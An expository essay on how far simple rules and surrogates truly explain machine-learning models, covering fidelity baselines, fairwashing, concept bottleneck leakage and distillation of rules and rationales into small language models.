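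## What agreement between a rule and a model shows

Suppose an engineer finds that the rule "block any comment that contains an insult" gives the same output as the comment filter on 97% of test comments. She might conclude that the filter blocks comments because they contain insults. That conclusion needs several premises besides the 97%:

- The rule and the filter agree more often than two systems would if each had simply learned the task.
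- They would agree about as often on comments unlike those in the test.
- If they agreed on every comment, they would rely on the same features and use them in the same way.
- Nobody picked this rule, out of many that match the filter about equally well, because it makes the filter look good.

Any of these can be false even when the fidelity is 97%.

### Agreement that comes from the task

An examiner who suspects two candidates of copying compares their wrong answers, because two people who know the subject will share most of the right ones anyway. Rules and classifiers call for the same check. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 95% accurate. Someone who has never run it learns a rule from the correct labels alone, and the rule is 92% accurate. With two labels, the rule and the classifier agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on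 this share of inputs:

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878

The rule therefore has a fidelity of 87.8% to a classifier that was not used to make it. But the rule repeats only 8% of the classifier's mistakes, or 4 of the 50 it makes in 1,000 inputs.

The two accuracies also limit how much fidelity can vary. In 1,000 inputs the classifier makes 50 mistakes and the rule makes 80. If they share e of these mistakes, they disagree on 130 − 2e inputs, so fidelity ranges from 87% when they share none to 97% when the rule repeats all 50 of the classifier's. A rise in fidelity of only 4.2 points, from 87.8% to 92%, means that the share of the classifier's mistakes that the rule repeats has risen from 8% to 50%.

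A fidelity figure therefore needs a baseline, such as the fidelity of the same kind of rule trained only on the correct labels. It also needs a separate figure for the model's errors, like the one Gao and colleagues gave for J-Miner. That figure needs a baseline too, because errors are rarely independent. For example, the filter and a rule that checks for rude words will probably both misclassify a sarcastic comment with no rude words, even if the two have little else in common.

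### Different cues, same outputs

Suppose the site's engineers collected most of their abusive examples from one regional football forum, whose users write in dialect. The filter learned to block comments written in dialect, while the engineer's rule blocks comments that contain insults. The table compares the two on 1,000 test comments and on 1,000 comments from a new forum where dialect is common and insults are rare.

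| Comment contains | Rule | Filter | Test comments | New forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and dialect | Block | Block | 190 | 50 |
| Insult only | Block | Allow | 20 | 10 |
| Dialect only | Allow | Block | 10 | 550 |
| Neither | Allow | Allow | 780 | 390 |

On the test comments, the rule and the filter agree 97% of the time. On the new forum they agree 44% of the time, and the filter blocks 550 comments that contain no insult. Only 30 of the test comments contain an insult without dialect or dialect without an insult, so the engineer could have noticed the difference only on those. The rule and the filter disagree on all 30. She could make more such comments by rewriting insults in standard English and polite remarks in dialect.

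The same question arises in a real dispute about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to predict the scores of a model that never uses it directly. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model. If she is right, ProPublica's surrogate included an objectionable cue that COMPAS doesn't use directly, whereas the surrogate in the filter example left out one that the filter does use.

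A rule could agree with a model on every possible input without describing how the model works. Suppose one program checks each comment against a list of insults, and another compares it with thousands of stored abusive comments. If both gave the same label to every possible comment, the insult rule would correctly describe what both programs block, but it would describe how only the first one works. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, uses a "weak notion" of explainability for analyses that reveal something about how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, even approximately. Such explanations are available for many kinds of model, but the survey warns that people must still assess whether they are faithful to the model's underlying mechanism.

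Nobody can test every input, so it matters how far agreement extends beyond the test set. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this on small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They trained the networks on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep, and tested whether each network could predict the right closing bracket. Then they simplified the part that finds the matching opening bracket, as researchers often do to interpret a network, and compared the simplified version with the original.

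One simplification compressed the numbers that determine which parts of its input the network attends to. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often made different predictions. On more deeply nested brackets, where the original was right about 75% of the time, a version with eight dimensions failed at some depths that the original handled. The compressed versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needs for unfamiliar patterns.

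Another simplification made the network use only the bracket with the highest score. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone who studied it would therefore overestimate the original, rather than underestimate it as they would from studying the compressed network.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of the networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but they matched about as well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one component cut agreement on those words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. The networks were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. But because the rest of the network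 was unchanged, each simplified version started out much closer to the original than a list of rules fitted from outside. There is little reason to expect such a list to match a model better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Rules chosen to flatter a model

Many different models can be equally accurate on the same task, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry see this as an opportunity, since a developer can choose the fairest or simplest of them. A company that has to explain a model it already uses has the same freedom in choosing a surrogate, and can abuse that freedom.

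Suppose a model predicts a high income for 150 of 500 men (30%) and 85 of 500 women (17%). A rule makes the same predictions, except that it switches 65 of the men from "high income" to "low income". It therefore predicts a high income for 17% of each group. The rule has a fidelity of 93.5% but shows no gap between men and women.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a computer can find readable rules of this kind. Their program, LaundryML, needs only the model's outputs. It searches for lists of if-then rules that make the following quantity small:

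(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K

Here the error is the share of people on whom the rule list disagrees with the model, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. Raising β gives more weight to hiding the gap in the search, and raising λ makes the list shorter. The program produces many candidate lists, and the company can pick the one it likes.

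The team tried this on two random forests, one predicting income from US census data and the other whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. They imagined a group suing over the decisions. From the rule lists that at least halved the unfairness, they chose the one with the highest fidelity. For income, the gap between men and women was 0.13 in the forest and 0.058 in the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. For reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 in the forest and 0.080 in the list, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%. A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the income forest and the least important in the rule list.

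The income result is more worrying because an auditor might accept 90.8% fidelity. The auditor should compare it with the fidelity of a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. That rule is perfectly fair by this measure, and it matches the forest on everyone the forest classifies as a low earner.

Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because the rule list only has to match the model on one person. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women whom the forest had classed as low earners. With β set to 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that also classed her as a low earner and showed no gap among people similar to her.

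In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the suing group, which might have helped an auditor catch the company. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such rules can also account for later decisions about other people, and that rules made for one model can work for another. The paper concludes that detection will be difficult and proposes calculating the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, an auditor can learn little about the model from the gap in any one surrogate. An auditor who can obtain the model's decisions can avoid this problem by measuring the gap in those decisions directly.

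### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to explaining black boxes even when everyone involved is honest. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so people could use it instead, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which tenth can't trust the explanation or the model.

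For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read from the start. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. She suggests calling surrogates fitted to a black box "summaries of predictions".

Her argument from the unknown tenth is weaker if the engineer states where the errors fall. Suppose a rule matches the filter on 776 of 800 short comments and 124 of 200 long ones. Its overall fidelity is 90%, but it is 97% for short comments and 62% for long ones, so a user can rely on the rule for short comments and ignore it for long ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues more generally that "carefully bounded approximations" can give scientific understanding without being entirely true. However, these rates apply only to comments like those the engineer tested, and they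 measure only agreement with the filter's outputs, so the rule can still cite a feature the filter doesn't use.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher addresses this harder part of the objection. Critics complain that a surrogate sometimes predicts something different from the model, and that it uses a different algorithm even when the predictions match. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent what they describe, yet people learn a great deal from them. In his view, a surrogate can help people understand a model without always matching its predictions or computing them in a similar way.

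Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but asks what the falsehood distorts. She applies an account on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they did not interact. This is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists can show this by adding terms for the interactions and finding that they contribute almost nothing.

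Sullivan's contrasting case is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan finds that leading explanation methods, including LIME, often fail the same test.

I think Sullivan's condition is the most useful answer to Rudin, because it turns a dispute about the word "explanation" into something an engineer can check.

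Whatever its fidelity, a rule that ignores dialect is misleading if changing the dialect can change the filter's decision, and a harmless simplification otherwise. Until someone has tested this, Rudin's "summary of predictions" is the accurate name for the rule. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) similarly holds that surrogates have scientific value only if researchers have validated them scientifically or with counterfactual tests.

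### Interventions on the parts a rule names

Researchers with a copy of the model can also intervene on its internal states. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with three models that read a table in which some rows have labels and predict the labels of the other rows without further training. The models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, are about equally accurate, at 85% to 86% on average over 49 datasets. The team proposed a simple rule for how each one turns its internal states into a prediction, and called a rule a faithful surrogate if it met four criteria:

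- Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, averaged over the datasets.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Its labels agree with the model's on unseen rows with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
- It survives an intervention that preserves only the components it names.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

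A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the rule and the model each give each label. Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that arises because both are accurate. With two equally common labels, C is 0.5. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate and make independent errors agree on 90.5% of inputs, which gives a kappa of 0.81 and passes the test. At 86% accuracy, they agree on 75.9% of inputs, and kappa is only 0.52. The threshold is therefore demanding on a typical dataset but not on an easy one, where the intervention matters more.

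The proposed rule for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. At layer 9, the model gives each labelled row a weight that reflects the attention that row receives, and the rule adds up the weights for each label. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the final internal states of the rows with each label and picks the label whose average is nearest. The vote met all four criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the nearest-average rule met them on 43. A vote was also the best rule for Mitra, but it failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the model's.

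When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 pay equal attention to every row at layer 9, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always giving the most common label. This shows that the model needs the attention pattern at that layer, but the model may use it for more than taking a vote. They acknowledge that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many labels. The vote's correlation with the model's probabilities fell from 0.93 with two labels to 0.80 with ten.

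They also applied each rule to the internal states of the other models. The table gives the resulting accuracy and the accuracy of two other rules: a vote among the five nearest rows and a trained linear classifier.

| Model | Model itself | Attention vote | Nearest average | Five nearest rows | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
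| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% | 77.6% |

The vote fails badly on TabICLv2, and the nearest-average rule fails badly on TabPFNv2, so the two models organise their information differently even though they are equally accurate. But three rules work about equally well for TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues prefer the nearest average to the linear classifier because it needs no further training and shows how the model clusters the internal states of rows with the same label. The vote falls 5.0 points short of TabPFNv2 on average, more than the shortfall that disqualified Mitra's rule. If these are the same runs in which the vote passed on 40 datasets, it must have missed by an average of about 14 points or more on the other nine.

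The rules also predict weaknesses in the models. If TabPFNv2 takes a vote among similar rows, flipping the labels of the rows closest to all the others should make its predictions worse. If TabICLv2 relies on distances, replacing every value with its rank within its column should do the same. Flipping labels lowered TabPFNv2's score by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3, and using ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1. Both changes hurt the two models more than they hurt an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data. But each change did similar damage to both models, so the results are weak evidence about which model follows which rule.

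Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple descriptions of behaviour that tests can refute, "not claims about internal computation". This position fits the evidence, though it is modest given that the rules have passed more tests than most surrogates.

### Pando: recovering rules that researchers planted

With most models, nobody knows the true rule, so an explanation can't be checked against it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this check possible by training models to follow known rules. They generated random decision trees that test between one and four of ten named fields, such as a car's colour or horsepower. They then trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to give the same yes-or-no answers as the trees. They kept only copies that were more than 95% accurate on validation examples, which left 720.

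A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true rule as their reason, and the rest learned to give a false reason based on fields that the true rule doesn't use. A second language model, the investigator, then received ten inputs with a trained model's answers. In some runs it also received the trained model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. The investigator wrote a rule, and another language model applied it to the other 90 inputs. The table shows how often these predictions matched the trained model's answers.

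| Extra information | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only two tools helped reliably, gradients and RelP, by about 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, and RelP is a related way of scoring each field's influence. True reasons helped more than any tool, and false ones did slight harm. The logit lens, which like J-Miner treats earlier layers as if they were the last, was no better than no tool.

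Zhong and colleagues investigated why the tools differed. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the field's name and value explained, but at most 2% for the tools that didn't help. The logit lens's output mainly reflected which field it was applied to. A tool can therefore show accurately what a model represents without showing what the model's answer depends on.

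The comparison with no extra information is a baseline of the same kind that fidelity needs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve on it:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I)

I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the stated reasons and the input already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, even a perfect investigator can gain at most 10 points. If the stated reasons already give the model's rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and the tool can add nothing.

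Pando also shows that prediction accuracy can reveal little about whether an investigator has found the right features. For trees that test four fields, investigators with RelP predicted 60.8% of answers correctly, against 57.2% for those with no extra information. But they were much better at naming the fields in the true rule, with an F1 of 0.567 against 0.340. To predict well, an investigator needs to know the thresholds as well as the fields. A method that copied the answer of the most similar example, without stating a rule, predicted 59.0% correctly.

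These were small models with clearly labelled fields and shallow rules, and real models are probably harder to investigate. Zhong and colleagues know which rule produced the training labels and that each model reproduces it more than 95% of the time. This answer key shows which fields should matter to the answer, but not the steps by which the model reaches it, and they do not claim that the trained models contain explicit decision trees.

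## Rules that a large model writes for a small one

An engineer can have a large language model write rules for a comment filter. If the filter checks each comment against the rules and decides by the result, the rules are part of its computation, which avoids the doubt that remains about how Pando's models reach their answers. If she only uses the rules to train a neural network, each rule is a hypothesis about what the network learned, and it can be false even if the network performs well.

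### Running the rules: concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is one way to apply such rules to text. One component scores the input on a set of named concepts, and a second, simpler component makes the decision from those scores. In early versions, people had to choose the concepts and label examples of each. Developers can now ask a large model to propose the concepts, and often to score the input on them too.

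Suppose a large model proposes four concepts for the comment filter, and the engineer fits their weights to the moderators' past decisions:

z = −3.5 + 3 · insult + 2 · reader + 4 · threat − 1 · argument

The concepts are whether a comment contains an insult, addresses another reader, makes a threat or discusses an argument, and each is 1 if true and 0 if not. The filter blocks the comment if z is above zero. "Your argument is as stupid as you are" scores −3.5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. "Your argument is wrong" scores −2.5 and gets through, as does "The minister is an idiot", which scores −0.5 because it doesn't address a reader. A moderator who thinks the filter has mistaken a joke for an insult can set the insult concept to 0 and see what the filter would decide. The filter uses this sum to decide, so the sum always matches the filter's decision, whereas a surrogate's output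 might not.

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) built classifiers of this kind with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku wrote ten yes-or-no features for each task and marked which ones each text had, and a logistic regression learned the weights. The program then gave Haiku the texts the classifier got wrong and a measure of how much each feature helped, and Haiku proposed a new set. The program repeated this 15 times and kept a new set only if it improved accuracy in cross-validation. The tasks were to sort news by topic, sort online comments by emotion, and predict which borrowers were at risk of default. The table gives accuracy on held-out examples.

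| Task | Weighted words | First ten features | Revised features | Haiku deciding directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (4 topics) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Comments (7 emotions) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The readable classifier was 8 points less accurate than Haiku alone on news. Its lead on emotions is too small to mean much, since each test set held only 100 texts. On credit risk, Haiku alone did no better than chance because it labeled 81% of a balanced test set "at risk". Butler and colleagues credit the readable features with exposing this bias, but counting Haiku's labels would also have revealed it.

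The revised credit features are mostly numerical thresholds, such as fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. Ordinary code could check these exactly, so the credit system could run without a language model once Haiku had written the features. The emotion features are less precise. One of them is "direct second-person hostile address", with "you're" and "you people" among its examples. A reader can look up its weight but can't tell whether Haiku marks it for every "you're" or only for hostile ones. Yue and Vance found that a later Haiku model flagged comments more often when they contained "you", which gives some reason to worry that Haiku marks the feature too broadly. Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated scorer can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend measuring the scorer's accuracy separately from the classifier's.

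*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree instead of a weighted sum. Each node holds a yes-or-no question in plain language, and a language model answers it for every input. To write a question, the program starts with a neutral one, shows a language model the training examples that question sorted wrongly, and prompts it for a better version. The program keeps the version that leaves the labels least mixed within the two branches. Someone who objects to a decision can follow the questions to the leaf and dispute a particular answer, but can't see how the language model arrived at it.

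Both systems need a large model for every decision. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses one only to propose the concepts. ChatGPT suggested 208 concepts for classifying film reviews by sentiment. A separate model scored each training review by its similarity to each concept, and a small language model, RoBERTa-base, learned to reproduce the scores. A linear layer that used few of the concepts then classified the reviews.

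This classifier was 90.1% accurate on film reviews, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Sun and colleagues raised its accuracy to 94.1% by correcting the training scores. They set a concept's score to zero whenever the review's label differed from the one ChatGPT had proposed the concept for. If "poor acting" is a concept for negative reviews, this correction removes its score even from a positive review that complains about the acting. RoBERTa therefore learns to give "poor acting" a high score only when the whole review seems negative. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from concept scores that already reflect the review's overall sentiment.

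### What else the scores contain

Researchers call this problem concept leakage, meaning that a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They trained one network to give the probabilities that a digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, and a second network to tell from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

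This happens because the probabilities are graded. A digit that looks somewhat like a 4 gets a higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so the two probabilities describe the digit's general shape. The first network had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so it hadn't learned to pass them on. The second network used the information about shape that the probabilities already contained.

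Leakage can be worse when the concepts leave out something that the decision needs. Suppose moderators block a comment if at least two of three things are true: it contains an insult, it addresses another reader, or it is all in capitals. The filter, however, scores only the first two. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure and trained the scorer and the decision together. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Predicting from the true values of the two scored concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but the network reached 0.999 because its scores for those concepts also encoded the third.

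The filter could do this by scoring an insult at 0.9 in a comment all in capitals and 0.6 in any other. Its decisions would be right, but its explanations would never mention capitals. Manual corrections would also go wrong. If a lower-case comment insults a politician without addressing a reader, the filter scores the insult at 0.6 and correctly lets the comment through. A moderator who confirms the insult and raises the score to 1 has in effect told the filter that the comment is in capitals, and the filter blocks it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such corrections can reduce the accuracy of leaky models. It measures leakage by how far a model exceeds the best accuracy that the true concepts allow:

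Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

For the digits, Λ is 69 − 50, or 19 percentage points. If the true concepts allow perfect accuracy, Λ is always zero, but the scores can still leak. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their network all three concepts, each score helped to predict the other two, even though the concepts were independent.

Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

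A concept's score can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. The wing concept responded to the whole bird, and the leg-colour concept did not focus on the leg. The researchers suspect that the mapping methods may partly explain these results, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with digits.

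#### Proposed remedies

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the scorer without the final labels, but the digit network was trained this way and still leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding unnamed concepts to capture whatever the named ones left out, but these did not reliably capture the missing fact and sometimes held information about the named concepts. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated failed too, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

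A simpler remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no answers, as Butler and colleagues do. The filter then can't signal capitals through the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that graded scores add to yes-or-no ones, so yes-or-no answers can't leak by that definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Ten such answers can form 1,024 patterns, and a classifier can learn from these patterns regardless of what the concepts are called. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) keeps graded scores but computes them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. It reports that this prevents the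 leakage.

A low leakage score doesn't by itself make a model readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more a predicted concept revealed about the label than the concept's true value did. The standard design scored 0.052, two others scored about 0.1, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the decision.

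Work on hate speech shows a milder version of this trade-off. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) had a language model score how well adjectives chosen by social scientists described a post, and a small classifier used those scores to classify the post. Performance improved by 1.8% on average when they also gave the classifier a language model's internal representation of the text. This suggests the adjectives missed something useful, but the improved classifier can base a decision on information that none of the adjectives describe.

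Another test is to remove concepts from a trained model. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) remove the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing as many random ones. They do this for several tasks, including detecting toxic comments. The concepts are at first unnamed numbers inside the model, and a language model helps to name them after training. If removing the chosen concepts changes the output much more than removing random ones, the model depends on those numbers. As Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that each number stands for a clean concept. They check the names separately, against the texts that activate each concept.

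### Using the rules only for training

Scoring every comment with a large model is expensive, so the engineer might use the rules to train a small network and then run it without them. In symbolic knowledge distillation, which West and colleagues introduced in 2021, a large model generates many short statements, a second model called a critic discards those it rates as poor, and a small model trains on the rest. Acharya and colleagues divide such methods into direct, multilevel and reinforcement learning methods. For the comment filter, one statement might be "a quoted insult is not abuse if the writer objects to it". The critic can check whether this is sensible, but it has no information about what the small model will learn from it.

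Rule distillation works with a rule that someone has already written. In the form that Wenkai Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model with the rule in its prompt teaches the same model without it. In its simplest form, the loss is:

L = H(p(y | r, x), q(y | x))

H is the cross-entropy, x is the comment, r is the rule and y is the label. The probabilities p come from the model with the rule, and q from the model without it. Suppose a comment quotes an insult to condemn it. The model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.9 with the rule about quoted insults in its prompt, and 0.3 without it. Training raises the probability without the rule towards 0.9, and the loss falls from 1.12 towards 0.33. The model then treats this comment as the rule requires, even without the rule in its prompt. But if most of the training examples contain quotation marks, the model could reduce its loss almost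 as well by treating quotation marks as a sign that a comment is acceptable. It would then allow an insult put in quotation marks for emphasis.

*SKIntern* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2024) gradually removes the written knowledge from the student's prompt during training, until only the question remains. For each training question, the teacher, GPT-3.5, writes a rationale and then more general notes, which summarize the method and give some background facts. The student trains to produce the rationale and the answer from a prompt that at first contains the question, the notes and a few solved examples. The fraction of the notes that remains, S, falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps, and a compression program chooses which words to keep. The number of examples is K × S, rounded down, where K is the starting number. With 200 words of notes, three examples and four stages, the prompt would contain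 about 200, 133, 67 and then 0 words of notes, and 3, 2, 1 and then 0 examples.

Liao and colleagues tested this with TinyLLaMA, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning questions. Its average score was 27.5, compared with 23.2 for a student trained on rationales alone. A rival method that retrieves written knowledge for every question scored 23.3 and needed almost four times as much computation. The score rose from 28.2 to 36.8 on easy science questions, but only from 7.9 to 8.1 on school mathematics, which is within the variation between runs.

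Liao and colleagues say the student internalises the notes into its parameters. Its higher scores show that training with the notes helped, but scores would also rise if the notes only made the rationales easier to imitate early in training. Testing whether the student had learned a particular note would require questions whose answers depend on that note.

Later experiments, such as Pando (2026), make such checks easier by starting from a known rule. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) takes its rules from randomly generated decision trees seven levels deep and from a fictional procedure for reviewing mortgage applications.

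### Changing one rule

The engineer can test whether her filter runs a rule by changing the rule, without retraining anything, and checking whether the filter's decisions change. In the weighted sum, she might set the weight for whether a comment addresses another reader to zero. The score of "Your argument is as stupid as you are" would then fall from 0.5 to −1.5, and the filter would allow it. If she had only trained a network on the rules, deleting one from her file would not change the network's decisions.

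The result can differ between parts of the same system. In Butler and colleagues' classifier, Haiku reads the definition of each feature every time it marks a text, so rewording a definition can change the marks. In Sun and colleagues' classifier, renaming "poor acting" to "weak plot" would change no score, because RoBERTa learned the scores in training and doesn't read the names. The classifier computes its output from the weights, but it learned what each concept means. Changing a weight can't reveal leakage either, because if the insult score also contains information about capitals, setting its weight to zero removes the effect of both.

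To test a rule that the network was only trained on, the engineer has to change the comments. For the rule about quoted insults, she could write one comment that reports and condemns an insult without using quotation marks, and another that insults a reader and puts the insult in quotation marks. A network that learned the rule should allow the first and block the second, while a network that learned to rely on quotation marks would probably do the opposite. She could also train a second network without the rule and compare the two to see what difference the rule made in training, but the first network might still have learned something other than the rule.

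## Training a small model on a large model's rationales

Many comments are abusive for reasons that no short list of rules covers. The engineer can instead have the large model write a rationale for each labelled comment, and train the filter on both the rationales and the labels. She hopes the filter will learn more from a sentence of reasoning than from a one-word label.

### Two training formats

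In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) made the label and the rationale separate tasks. Each comment appears twice in the training data. After a prefix that asks for a label, the student learns to output "abusive", and after a prefix that asks for a rationale, it learns to output the teacher's reason. The loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | label prefix, xᵢ)

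L_rationale = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | rationale prefix, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a comment, yᵢ its label, rᵢ the teacher's rationale, N the number of comments and λ the weight on the rationales. After training, the filter can label a comment without writing anything else, so it takes no more compute to run than a filter trained without rationales. If a moderator asks for a reason, the filter writes one in a separate run, so that reason can't have helped to produce the label. Training on rationales may still have affected the label, because both tasks adjust the same parameters.

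The other format puts the rationale before the answer in a single output. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used it in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*. The loss splits into two parts:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [log P(rᵢ | xᵢ) + log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, rᵢ)]

The label now comes after the rationale, so the student can use the rationale to choose it. The loss doesn't force it to, since the student can still predict the label from the comment and ignore the rationale it has just written. The rationale also accounts for most of the loss. Suppose the rationale has 60 tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.6, while the label is a single token with a probability of 0.5. The rationale then contributes 30.6 to the loss and the label 0.7, or about 2% of the total. In addition, the student learns to predict labels that follow the teacher's rationales, but in use it has to predict them after its own.

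Both papers reported large gains for small models. Hsieh and colleagues used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM as the teacher and T5 models as students. On ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a 770-million-parameter T5 trained with rationales beat PaLM using 80% of the available examples. The same T5 trained on labels alone did not match PaLM even with all the examples. The format also mattered. Training a 220-million-parameter T5 to produce the label and the rationale as separate tasks raised its ANLI accuracy from about 44% to about 50%, while training it to write the rationale before the label brought no gain.

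Li and colleagues distilled a version of GPT-3 into models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. They found it essential to sample many rationales for each question, typically 30. Human raters judged the students' rationales to be comparable to the teacher's. These ratings measure plausibility and don't show whether the students' answers depended on the rationales.

These results are from 2023 and used teachers that wrote a few sentences per question. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought, often called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and putting the trace before the answer became the usual format.

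Some developers now treat imitation as only the first stage. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. The students first imitated rationales from Qwen2.5-72B that went through four steps: the facts, the relevant articles of law, the charge and the sentence. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct outcomes, for including all four steps and for steps that fitted together. Kang and colleagues scored the predicted sentence as

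exp(−3 · |predicted − actual| / actual)

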